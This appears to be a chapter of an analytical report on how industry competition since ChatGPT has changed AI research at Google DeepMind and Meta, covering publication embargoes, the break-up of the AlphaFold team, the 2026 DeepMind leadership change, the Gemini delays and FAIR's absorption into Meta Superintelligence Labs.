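Companies' output of AI preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, was still growing in 2023. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that the number of AI preprints written entirely by industry authors grew by 11.9% from 2021 to 2022 and by 25.8% from 2022 to 2023, or about 41% over the two years. The number of joint papers by industry and university authors grew faster, and the number of purely academic papers grew fastest. These figures include an adjustment for papers whose authors'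 employers were unknown. They end in 2023, too early to capture the embargo, and many of that year's papers must have described work that began before Dean announced his rule.

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) comes closest to a result about Google itself. Google ranked first or second among institutions publishing on LLMs every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, universities such as Tsinghua in Beijing and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had taken the leading positions. This timing would fit well if the 2023 rule took a year or so to affect published papers. But Google could also have lost its rank without publishing less, because many more university researchers began working on language models after ChatGPT made the subject popular.

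It is also hard to decide which papers belong to a company. Coakley and colleagues count a paper as industrial if even one of its authors works for a company, whether that person led the project or spent a summer at the company. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. They note that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a job at a major laboratory. A company can therefore appear on more papers without its own staff publishing more.

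Nolan reports that Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. At that rate the staff doubles in about three years, so if the number of papers stayed the same, the number per person would halve.

Even a perfect count of papers would not show whether companies withhold their most valuable results, which is the main concern about the rules. If a laboratory that writes 100 papers a year keeps the best five secret, its published output falls by only 5%, although those five may contain most of what competitors and universities wanted to know.

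Citations would capture some of this difference, since important papers collect more of them. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to an analysis by the startup Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. A decline in that share would be more informative than a decline in the number of papers. But citations build up slowly, and they can't measure the importance of papers a company doesn't release.

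Daniel Zhang, who managed policy initiatives at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), told Albergotti in 2024 that large technology companies still published many papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked. By then, Google had disclosed little about how Gemini worked. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies are withholding key information.

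The papers that companies do publish have become easier to check. Coakley and colleagues looked for seven kinds of detail that help other scientists repeat an experiment, including computer code, data and a description of the hardware. Academic papers generally included more of this detail until 2017, and industry papers have included more since 2018. The researchers suggest that the industry papers still reaching conferences may be essentially academic work, or that the code in them no longer offers a competitive advantage. Both explanations fit the idea that companies publish what they can share without hurting their business, though the change started well before Google's publishing rules.

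### Secrecy, misuse and the pace of research

The commercial argument for secrecy is that Google pays for the salaries, the chips and the failed experiments, while a competitor that reads the paper gets the successful result for free. If this happens too often, shareholders may reasonably ask why Google does the research at all. A company that can keep a result to itself for six months has more reason to fund the next one. This argument is better at justifying a delay than permanent secrecy, especially once competitors have found the result independently.

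Others defend secrecy on safety grounds. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AGI would eventually be extremely powerful. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had released an earlier language model, GPT-2, in stages, starting with a smaller, less capable version. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, argues that people with bad intentions can download an openly released AI system, remove its safety features and use it for whatever they like.

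Harris is talking about finished models, however, while Google's rules cover papers. Someone who downloads a model can use it immediately, but using a new training method from a paper also takes engineers, data and a great many chips, so the paper is mainly useful to other large laboratories. A paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is more dangerous, because almost anyone could try the method. Misuse is therefore a good reason to review some papers carefully, but it's hard to see how it could justify hiding Gemini's poor results in a comparison, since users need that information to choose a model safely.

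Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a different limit on publishing. In 2024 it said that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but withheld findings about how to make models more capable, for competitive reasons. Such a policy at least exempts the research the public most needs from commercial secrecy, although some work, such as a study of how a model reasons, could count as either safety or capabilities research.

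Critics of secrecy say it slows the whole field. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose Norwegian company Iris.ai builds AI tools for science, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions marked the end of an era of openness. She said it was hard to imagine the laboratory releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold isn't a very good example, because it predicts the shapes of proteins, and the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI with strategic value to Google. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the startup Imbue, told Albergotti that the lack of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations", and that the most successful AI companies were building on ideas from Google or universities.

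People at leading laboratories tend to disagree. Several have told Albergotti that secrecy makes little difference, because researchers change employers so often that the companies might as well publish. Zeki's figures make this plausible. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. But these moves spread ideas among a few rich companies and do much less for a university or a small startup, so if people at the laboratories are right, Google's rules mostly keep information from people who were never its main competitors.

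Hassabis thinks the retreat from open research slows progress, but he told Albergotti in an interview that it "may be a good thing that it's not as fast", since society has many questions to settle before AGI arrives. Anyone who shares this view could support secrecy for reasons unrelated to Google's profits, but they would have to show that it slows the development of powerful models more than it slows outside safety research. The movement of staff between laboratories suggests that secrecy slows outside safety research more.

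Limits on publishing most clearly harm long-horizon research when a company has no use for its own discovery. Albergotti gives the example of RISC, a simpler design for computer processors that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside because it served no business purpose. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley learned of it and spent years developing it with government money. Practically every smartphone now contains a processor of this kind. A six-month embargo would have made little difference to the Berkeley researchers, but a rule that IBM could publish only after making a product might have kept the idea from them for much longer.

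## Google DeepMind in 2026: the AlphaFold team and the change of leadership

AlphaFold was the most celebrated research that DeepMind gave away and became a standard example of what a company laboratory can achieve by spending years on one scientific problem. In late July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. A week later, Demis Hassabis stopped running the laboratory day to day.

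### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. Over about 50 years, they had worked out the shapes of roughly 170,000 proteins, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*.

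AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, usually in minutes or hours. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had already determined. The program also compares the protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded shape.

DeepMind could measure its progress in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. AlphaFold 2 dominated the contest in 2020, and DeepMind later put more than 200 million predictions into a free database. Researchers have since used them in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* says that Hassabis's decision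 to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

This was long-horizon research, because scientists had been attempting such predictions since the 1970s and nobody knew whether a neural network would succeed. It was less clearly exploratory, because DeepMind picked one target and built a team around it, as it had with AlphaGo. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland who co-founded CASP, told Scientific American that DeepMind liked the problem because it "could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way".

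### The break-up of the team

The Financial Times found that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work over the previous year. DeepMind confirmed the moves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some now work on projects built around Gemini, and others on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Others joined Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021 and that Hassabis also runs.

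The newspaper based its finding on its own analysis of staff moves and on accounts from people familiar with them, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). DeepMind replied that the moves reflected its changing scientific priorities. It also told Engadget that many of the researchers behind AlphaFold were still advancing science and technology across Google, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. That is compatible with the report, because these researchers could be doing such work without still working together on protein structure.

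Early in 2026, John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team and shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, joined "Code Strike" with a colleague, Jonas Adler. Google had assembled the group to improve its models' programming and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. This is the clearest sign in the AlphaFold case that competition drew people away from science, though it is not quite conclusive, because Jumper may have wanted the transfer. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, writes that after the Nobel Prize Jumper kept working on how proteins bind to one another and to drug molecules, but was also intrigued by using LLMs as tools for science.

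In June, Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, followed him. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that all three had been core members of the company and that their departures had come as a surprise. Jumper has not publicly explained why he left. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports that in his announcement he thanked Hassabis for taking "a real chance" on him by letting him lead AlphaFold six months after his PhD.

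Kahn, a journalist who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that he left for money and thinks he must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. The company launched a version of Claude for biology and drug discovery in 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it plans to do more in biology. If Kahn is right, Google moved a leading scientist towards coding to compete with Anthropic, then lost him because Anthropic offered him better scientific work. But Kahn is relying on his reading of Jumper's character, and Jumper may have had several reasons.

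Two published figures for departures from the AlphaFold team look inconsistent. According to the Financial Times, nearly a quarter of the AlphaFold authors whom DeepMind had employed full-time were no longer at the company. Nolan reports that Zeki Data counted 13 departures (45%) among 29 named authors on the AlphaFold2 paper. A quarter of 29 would be about seven people, so the counts appear to differ by roughly six.

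The two counts don't measure the same thing, however. The newspaper looked at more than one research paper and included only full-time DeepMind employees. It also appears to have counted people who moved to Isomorphic Labs separately from those who left altogether, while Zeki counted departures from DeepMind, which could include such moves. The dates differ too. Zeki compiled its data in August, when Oriol Vinyals, an author of the AlphaFold2 paper who had long since moved to Gemini, left Google. The counts can't be reconciled exactly without the two lists of names, but the lower figure is probably the better guide to how many people Alphabet lost. On either count, more authors had stayed than had left, so for most of them the main change was in what they worked on.

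### From grand challenges to Gemini

Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the Financial Times that the laboratory had focused on "grand challenges" for nine years, giving every project a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind is now also building systems based on Gemini that can assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

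The two approaches differ in who chooses the scientific question. For AlphaFold, DeepMind chose the question, gathered relevant data and designed a program to answer it. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well, but a fusion physicist has no use for it. A Gemini-based assistant starts from a general model, and scientists in many fields bring it their own questions. Kahn reports that DeepMind has already built such a system, which can act as an "AI scientist".

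The newer approach suits a company in a race because improvements to Gemini's reasoning or coding probably improve the scientific assistant too, and the same chips and staff can serve both. AlphaFold was far less useful to the Gemini team. A manager dividing a limited number of chips will therefore find it easier to justify science that uses Gemini than a separate, specialised program. Kohli did not give this as his reason, and he could have reached the same strategy simply by concluding that general models had become good enough to help scientists.

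DeepMind sent AlphaFold researchers to enzyme design, fusion and genomics, which are all specific scientific fields, so The Decoder's conclusion that DeepMind is abandoning its old approach seems too strong. Kahn is more careful. He notes that DeepMind still has a large team applying AI to fundamental science, but reports a sense that science has become less of a priority than it was just before ChatGPT. He gives no figures for this impression, though it fits what some staff say. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

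### Whether the work was finished

Many scientists outside DeepMind explain the break-up more simply, saying the team had done what it set out to do. Moult, who said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem of predicting structures, was not surprised that DeepMind had moved on. "They did it," he told Scientific American. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School whose group pioneered methods that helped lead to AlphaFold, said she would have done exactly the same.

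The field also no longer depends on the team. DeepMind has kept the database and the prediction server running. In 2024 it released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academic researchers use the trained model. Independent groups have since built their own versions and extensions. Moult doubts that the break-up will seriously affect the work's usefulness, because "other people are now doing it, too".

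DeepMind also told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times' finding that most of the authors had moved within the past year, unless the team broke up gradually and each side is stressing a different part of the process. Researchers who changed projects before the summer of 2025 were not responding to Google's difficulties of 2026, but they may have been responding to earlier stages of the race, which began at the end of 2022.

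"Largely solved" applies to the task that CASP set, and structural biology has harder problems left. Many proteins work as parts of larger molecular machines, so the shape of a single protein only partly explains how it works. Some proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to a protein whose shape is changing. Predicting binding matters in medicine because most drugs work by binding to a protein. AlphaFold 3 made progress on binding but didn't solve the problem, and Moult said there was "a whole string of these problems".

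DeepMind could have kept a team together to work on the remaining problems, and for a while it did. After winning the contest in 2020, it went on to build AlphaFold 3, and Jumper was still working on binding after the Nobel Prize in late 2024. So having finished its original task can't fully explain why the team ended when it did. Some of the remaining work probably continues at Isomorphic Labs, but Kahn points out that Isomorphic pursues science for commercial purposes. It has partnerships with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly, and has less reason than DeepMind had to share its results publicly.

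Moult and Marks can judge whether the science was finished, but they took no part in Google's decision about what its researchers should do next. Their evidence explains why DeepMind could break up the team with little harm to biology, but not why a Nobel laureate in chemistry spent part of 2026 on a coding team. DeepMind would probably have given its AlphaFold researchers new problems eventually even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and those problems might well have included fusion and genomics. Code Strike seems much less likely without a competitor to catch. How much of the break-up to attribute to competition depends on how many people went to each kind of project. DeepMind hasn't given those numbers, and they don't appear in second-hand reports of the Financial Times' account.

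### The leadership change of August 2026

On 5 August Sundar Pichai told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nobody took the title of chief executive. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news.

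Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to focus on the big picture and influence what came next. He also planned to put more effort into Isomorphic, because he has always thought that improving human health should be AI's first application. Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate its work and stay at the frontier, but that there had also never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI and science. He presented the change as a way to do both. According to the memos, which Google published, Hassabis would focus on the second aim and advise Kavukcuoglu on models and research.

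Kavukcuoglu has a broader role, overseeing the development of Gemini, what Pichai called "Frontier AI research", and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's tools for developers. He is therefore responsible for Gemini's success and also has authority over much of the research that competes with it for people and chips. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he said his priority was "delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap as we progress toward AGI". But he also has experience with slow research. He started DeepMind's deep-learning team and helped lead its work on DQN, a program that learned to play video games, years before the laboratory had a commercial product to defend.

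The change was less sudden than it looked. In June 2025 Pichai had already made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, to lead its AI-powered product development. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California and reported directly to Pichai in the new role, but still reported to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). This partly supports a DeepMind engineer's claim that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. The engineer was one of four current and former employees interviewed by Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

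Three of the engineers saw the reshuffle as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View and a loss of independence for DeepMind. One called it a small step in a continuing trend and said many people were upset. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would remain in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu. The formal structure supports the engineers' claim about a transfer of power, since the head of the laboratory now works in California and reports to Pichai as one of his senior vice presidents. It will take a few years of funding decisions to tell whether DeepMind has kept its research autonomy.

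Jeff Dean's departure became public on the same afternoon. After 27 years at Google, he was leaving to start a company to speed up scientific discovery, with Alphabet among its investors. Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Vinyals went with him. Dean and Hassabis, who had led Google's main deep-learning groups before the 2023 merger, had both given up their posts within a day. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

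Some people outside Google thought the change reflected a disagreement about research. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription business Every, wrote that Google needed to catch up in coding to be competitive, but that Hassabis thought other fundamental directions, such as world models, mattered more for his long-term goal. World models are AI systems that learn to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Shipper's suggestion is plausible, but he cited no inside knowledge. A source familiar with the matter gave Axios a more ordinary explanation, that Kavukcuoglu had been more closely involved than Hassabis in recent model releases and had handled Google's internal politics well.

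### The late Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's most important product was badly late, though the company did not attribute the change of leadership to delays. In May 2026 Pichai said that its next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would come out in June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July. Google was taking extra time to improve the model's coding, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Outlook Business. Meanwhile it released smaller, cheaper models called Flash. By August the best of them ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

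Engineers traced the trouble to choices made in the summer of 2025. One told Nolan that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals went ahead with coding and with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A DeepMind employee who worked on training models gave much the same account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding and agents and said its teams were focused on them. This makes the engineers' account more credible, though it doesn't confirm their explanation of how Google fell behind.

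If the engineers are right, Google focused so hard on the product that threatened it in 2022 that it was slow to see the next one, and competition hurt it even commercially. But more blue-sky research would not necessarily have helped, because coding agents were already a practical line of development that rivals were pursuing openly. Google could have followed them without a scientific breakthrough.

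One engineer also told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the feeling that "you need to catch up", and said that people burn out when it is always crunch time. Sergey Brin had recommended those hours in his memo to the Gemini staff the year before. Another engineer said that Google usually responded to serious underperformance with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities", but did not say which projects had lost compute.

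Half a dozen current and former employees who spoke to Axios gave different causes for low morale. Some blamed always feeling one step behind competitors, while others blamed an April 2026 agreement that lets the US military use Google's AI on classified work. Several employees have said publicly that they resigned over the agreement. Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both expected to go public, also gave researchers a financial reason to leave.

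Google denied that poor morale had held back its models or that employees were leaving in large numbers over the military deal. It said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accepted. These figures are evidence against large-scale departures, but they would look much the same if a few of the most important researchers left and Google easily filled the ordinary vacancies. The criticism also came from only a few sources.

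In June, current and former employees made nearly the opposite complaint to Kahn, describing DeepMind as bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. Kahn suggests that Google may have relaxed after fending off the threat to its search business, because it can reach billions of users even with a model that roughly matches its rivals'. A company can be short-sighted in this way without rushing. The two accounts may also describe different parts of Google, with engineers rushing to finish work that managers were slow to approve.

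Google's finances were getting tighter in 2026. The company was on course to spend $190 billion that year, and its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and investing in it, had turned negative, largely because of AI. A basic-science team costs very little by comparison, so money was not an obvious constraint on long-horizon research. But investors were asking when the spending would pay off, and a project such as AlphaFold, which earned little directly, did not help Google answer them.

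### Gemini 4

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Instead, it presented Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, nearly a year after Gemini 3. It gave the model first to a small group of cybersecurity partners and took part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Google said the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Bloomberg reported the same day that some employees had found its performance lacking in internal tests. Google said this was inaccurate.

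Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model. By December 2026, Gemini 4 was among the strongest publicly available models, along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had abandoned a flagship release and waited several more months for a better one, which it had not done with Bard in 2023.

Google designed Gemini 4 for long, complex tasks in software engineering, finance, law and cybersecurity. Its engineers had said that the company neglected coding and agents in 2025, so the laboratory spent much of 2026 catching up. Jumper and Adler, who had previously worked on proteins, were part of that effort for a few months.

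## Meta: from FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta reorganised its AI work at least five times between June 2022 and August 2025. Over that period FAIR went from being the research arm of a central AI organisation to being one of four groups under a new chief AI officer, who told staff that FAIR would supply ideas for Meta's largest models.

### The June 2022 reorganisation

The first of these changes came six months before ChatGPT's launch. On 2 June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation and handed most of it to the product groups. Teams working on advertising, recommendations and user protection joined product engineering, while FAIR moved into the research arm of Reality Labs, the virtual-reality division. Meta (2022) said the central organisation had struggled to integrate AI deeply enough into products. Jerome Pesenti, who had led the organisation and planned its break-up,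 left the company.

When Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, it promised that FAIR's mission and charter would "remain unchanged" and kept Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and Yann LeCun in charge. Reality Labs was also a long-term investment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was spending tens of billions of dollars on a virtual world called the metaverse. Many FAIR researchers still left after the move, before ChatGPT launched.

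Cost cutting also affected Meta's researchers before competition from ChatGPT did. In November 2022, the company laid off its entire Probability team, a 50-person research group that worked on infrastructure for machine learning, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, after Meta had announced the layoffs, so they could not have been a response to it.

### The "year of efficiency" and the first Llama

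Zuckerberg called 2023 the "year of efficiency". By the time the layoffs ended, Meta had cut nearly a quarter of its workforce, CNBC reports. In the same months, according to people who worked there, ChatGPT caught Meta off guard and created an urgent need for more LLM resources. Like Google, Meta was trying to save money and catch up at the same time. But ChatGPT threatened Meta's income less directly than Google's, because Meta sells advertising on social networks and has no large search business.

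FAIR published Meta's answer to ChatGPT, Llama, in February 2023. Goldman describes it as the first freely available generative AI model that could rival those of the leading companies. Llama 2 followed in July and set off a wave of work by outside developers. The first Llama paper appeared less than three months after ChatGPT, so FAIR had probably begun the work before ChatGPT's launch. Meta had funded the lab without knowing whether its research would prove useful, and that research supplied a language model when the company suddenly needed one.

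Within six months, more than half of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left Meta. Goldman cites a September 2023 report that many of FAIR's Llama researchers had left after a fight over compute with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. Two of those who left founded Mistral AI in France.

This was a fight over chips between researchers who were all building language models, not a clash between science and products. *Meta Platforms' AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (The Star, 2025) covers an interview with Tian Yuandong, a research director at FAIR until Meta laid him off in 2025. He said that limited computing resources had set off conflicts inside the group as LLMs became a major focus of AI development around the world. When two large models are already competing for a laboratory's chips, a researcher who wants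 to train a robot has to compete with both.

### Drug therapies and proteins

Former employees told CNBC that Zuckerberg and other executives had become convinced that LLMs were game-changing, and so had less incentive to let FAIR researchers work on far-flung projects. They said research that seemed to have no effect on Meta's core business, such as FAIR's work on using AI to improve drug therapies, lost priority.

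If they are right, the executives' beliefs had changed as well as Meta's competitive position, and the executives might have moved researchers towards LLMs even if Meta had not been behind its rivals. As with the merger at Google, competition better explains the speed of the change.

Meta also dropped its protein research. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the company had laid off the team of about a dozen scientists that spring, and presented this as part of a shift from purely scientific projects to AI that could make money. The team had trained a language model on the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of text. The scientists hid some of the amino acids in each sequence, and the model learned to fill them in. In doing so, the model learned enough about which parts of a protein depend on one another to help predict the protein's shape. Unlike AlphaFold, it did not need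 to look up related proteins first, which made it less accurate but much faster. In late 2022 the team published predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins.

Meta's dismissal of its protein team is a clearer loss of exploratory research than the break-up of the AlphaFold team at Google DeepMind. A social-media company had no obvious use for protein structures, so the work can only have started because FAIR's researchers were free to pursue it. DeepMind also found its scientists other jobs, several of them in science, whereas Meta dismissed the protein team within months of its largest result. The case doesn't establish why Meta did so. Meta was laying off thousands of people whose work had nothing to do with research, and a dozen biologists would have been vulnerable in any year of cuts. The team was using language models, which suggests that Meta's managers cared less about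 the technology than about its purpose.

### Consolidation with GenAI

In January 2024 Meta consolidated FAIR with GenAI, its product group for generative AI. A former leader of FAIR told Goldman that it was a "blow". FAIR kept its name and its own head, but it moved from a division with a distant and doubtful payoff to one overseen by Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that Cox was there to bridge the gap between research and GenAI.

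FAIR also lost Llama, whose first two versions it had developed. A GenAI team under Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, took over the later versions, with little involvement from FAIR. Former employees told Goldman that Meta had steadily given less priority to open-ended research since the consolidation and shifted resources to GenAI's products. One, who had left in 2023 to found a startup and was therefore judging from outside, said that Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR at this point". Meta's later decisions support his view.

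The former employees who spoke to Goldman said that FAIR had access to less compute than the generative-AI teams. That would be true of almost any lab in a company where other teams train very large models, and FAIR might still have had more chips than in 2019. Those who spoke to CNBC made a more serious claim, that GenAI's higher status in the company was drawing both compute and people away from FAIR. Many researchers had transferred to GenAI, and others had left to join competitors or start research companies.

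Meta does not discuss how it divides its compute, and none of the former employees gave figures, but the stronger claim has held up fairly well. In October 2025, people familiar with the matter said that FAIR and the product teams had been competing for computing resources (Buntz, 2025, *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*). Tian, who spoke under his own name a few weeks later, also described conflict over scarce chips. Early in 2025, Meta had eliminated the job of Kim Hazelwood, a FAIR director who helped oversee the unit that managed the laboratory's computing resources. Her job was part of a company-wide cut of 5%, so its elimination may have had little to do with FAIR, but it was an odd job to cut if Meta was trying to protect the researchers' access to chips.

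Some staff worried that Meta would end up chasing discoveries made elsewhere. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said matched its American counterparts at a fraction of the training cost. Former employees told CNBC that R1 also took Meta by surprise, and that Meta quickly used some of DeepSeek's techniques in Llama 4. They blamed Meta's neglect of experimental work. Their complaint is reasonable, but DeepSeek's advances were in training language models, which was what Meta was concentrating on. Meta seems to have lacked good research on LLMs, which is a different problem from having too few people working on proteins or robots. Its experience also helps explain why a company might think it can do without discoveries of its own, since Meta had DeepSeek's techniques in its next model within about three months.

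### Pineau's departure and the "new beginning"

In April 2025 Pineau, who had led FAIR since 2023, announced that she would leave at the end of May. She wrote on LinkedIn that as the race for AI accelerated it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work". Many former employees told CNBC they weren't surprised and saw her departure as confirming Meta's move from research to products. One told Goldman that the lab had been "dying a slow death".

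Pineau herself said in a statement that there was still "strong support for exploratory research" at Meta and for FAIR as a distinct organisation, and that the time was right for her to move on. Departing executives rarely criticise their employers, so this is weak evidence in Meta's favour, though it is specific and comes from the person who knew the laboratory's budget best.

LeCun told Goldman by email that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR" but "more like a new beginning". He said the laboratory would return to what he called advanced machine intelligence, or AMI, meaning machines that understand the world, reason, plan and learn as efficiently as animals and people do. He argued that having GenAI as a separate product group freed FAIR to concentrate on longer-term research.

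This argument has some merit, because while FAIR was building Llama, its best people were working on a model that Meta needed immediately. Giving that job to another team could in principle have protected the rest of the laboratory, provided that FAIR kept enough chips and researchers to use its freedom. Meta's statement to Goldman was less encouraging. Meta promised that FAIR would pursue ambitious long-term goals, but added that these "will ultimately allow us to build our best products".

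Meta replaced Pineau with Rob Fergus, one of FAIR's founders, who had been a research director at Google DeepMind. Fergus wrote that Meta's commitment to FAIR and to long-term research "remains unwavering". Later in May, Cox reorganised the AI teams again to speed up new products. He left FAIR outside the new structure but moved one of its teams, which worked on multimedia, to the unit that built Llama, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. The loss to FAIR was small and no jobs were cut, but it was the same kind of transfer that former employees had been describing, and it came within weeks of Meta's assurances.

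### The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

Llama 4 had come out in April 2025, a few days after Pineau's announcement, and was widely seen as a disappointment. Researchers complained that the release was rushed and that the test results may have been inflated. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that the model "was considered a flop". The GenAI product group had built Llama 4, so its failure damaged that group more than FAIR. Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's entire AI operation.

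Zuckerberg began by asking for advice from Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old co-founder of Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data to AI developers. They spoke by phone for about 44 minutes that April, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes a podcast on which Zuckerberg recalled the main points. Wang believed that a company needed very good researchers rather than a lot of them, and should be willing to start again from scratch. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired Wang as Meta's chief AI officer.

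Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to staff obtained by Fortune (2025). He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "coming into sight" and that he wanted Meta to lead the way. MSL would contain Meta's existing AI teams, including FAIR, and a new laboratory to develop the next generation of models. To recruit for MSL, Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million, typically spread over several years.

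FAIR did not fit this plan well. It had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and LeCun doubted that LLMs would reach even human-level intelligence. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped create ChatGPT, chief scientist of MSL. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2025) that LeCun would remain chief scientist of FAIR and report to Wang. LeCun had previously reported to Cox, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

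In August Wang divided MSL into four groups: TBD Lab, FAIR, and two that handled products and infrastructure. TBD Lab, a small team that would train Meta's largest models, had the highest status. In a memo quoted by Techyes, Wang wrote that FAIR would be "an innovation engine for MSL" and that Meta would try to put many of FAIR's ideas and projects into TBD Lab's large training runs. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* calls this a major shift for FAIR, which had always worked more like an independent academic laboratory.

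Wang's plan could help some FAIR researchers. They would normally test a new training method on a small model, but many improvements that work at that size disappear in larger models, and only a team with TBD Lab's chips can find out which ones still work. Under the plan, good ideas from FAIR could reach the company's most expensive experiment.

But the plan also changed how Meta judged research. If FAIR's purpose is to support large training runs, a better way to train LLMs counts as a success within months, while a discovery about proteins hardly counts at all. A researcher who believes, as LeCun does, that human-level AI needs a different approach is even worse off, because TBD Lab has no use for an alternative to the kind of model it is building. Wang's memo left some room for new directions, including what he called an "omni model", but he assigned them to TBD Lab. FAIR's official task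 no longer required long-horizon work, though FAIR could still do it if Fergus and Wang chose to protect it.

### Review before publication

Soon afterwards Meta began requiring additional review of FAIR's research before publication. The Information, a technology news site, learned of the change from two people familiar with it. Six people said some members of the lab saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta was also pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which could help competitors. LeCun was so unhappy that he mused to colleagues in September about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist.

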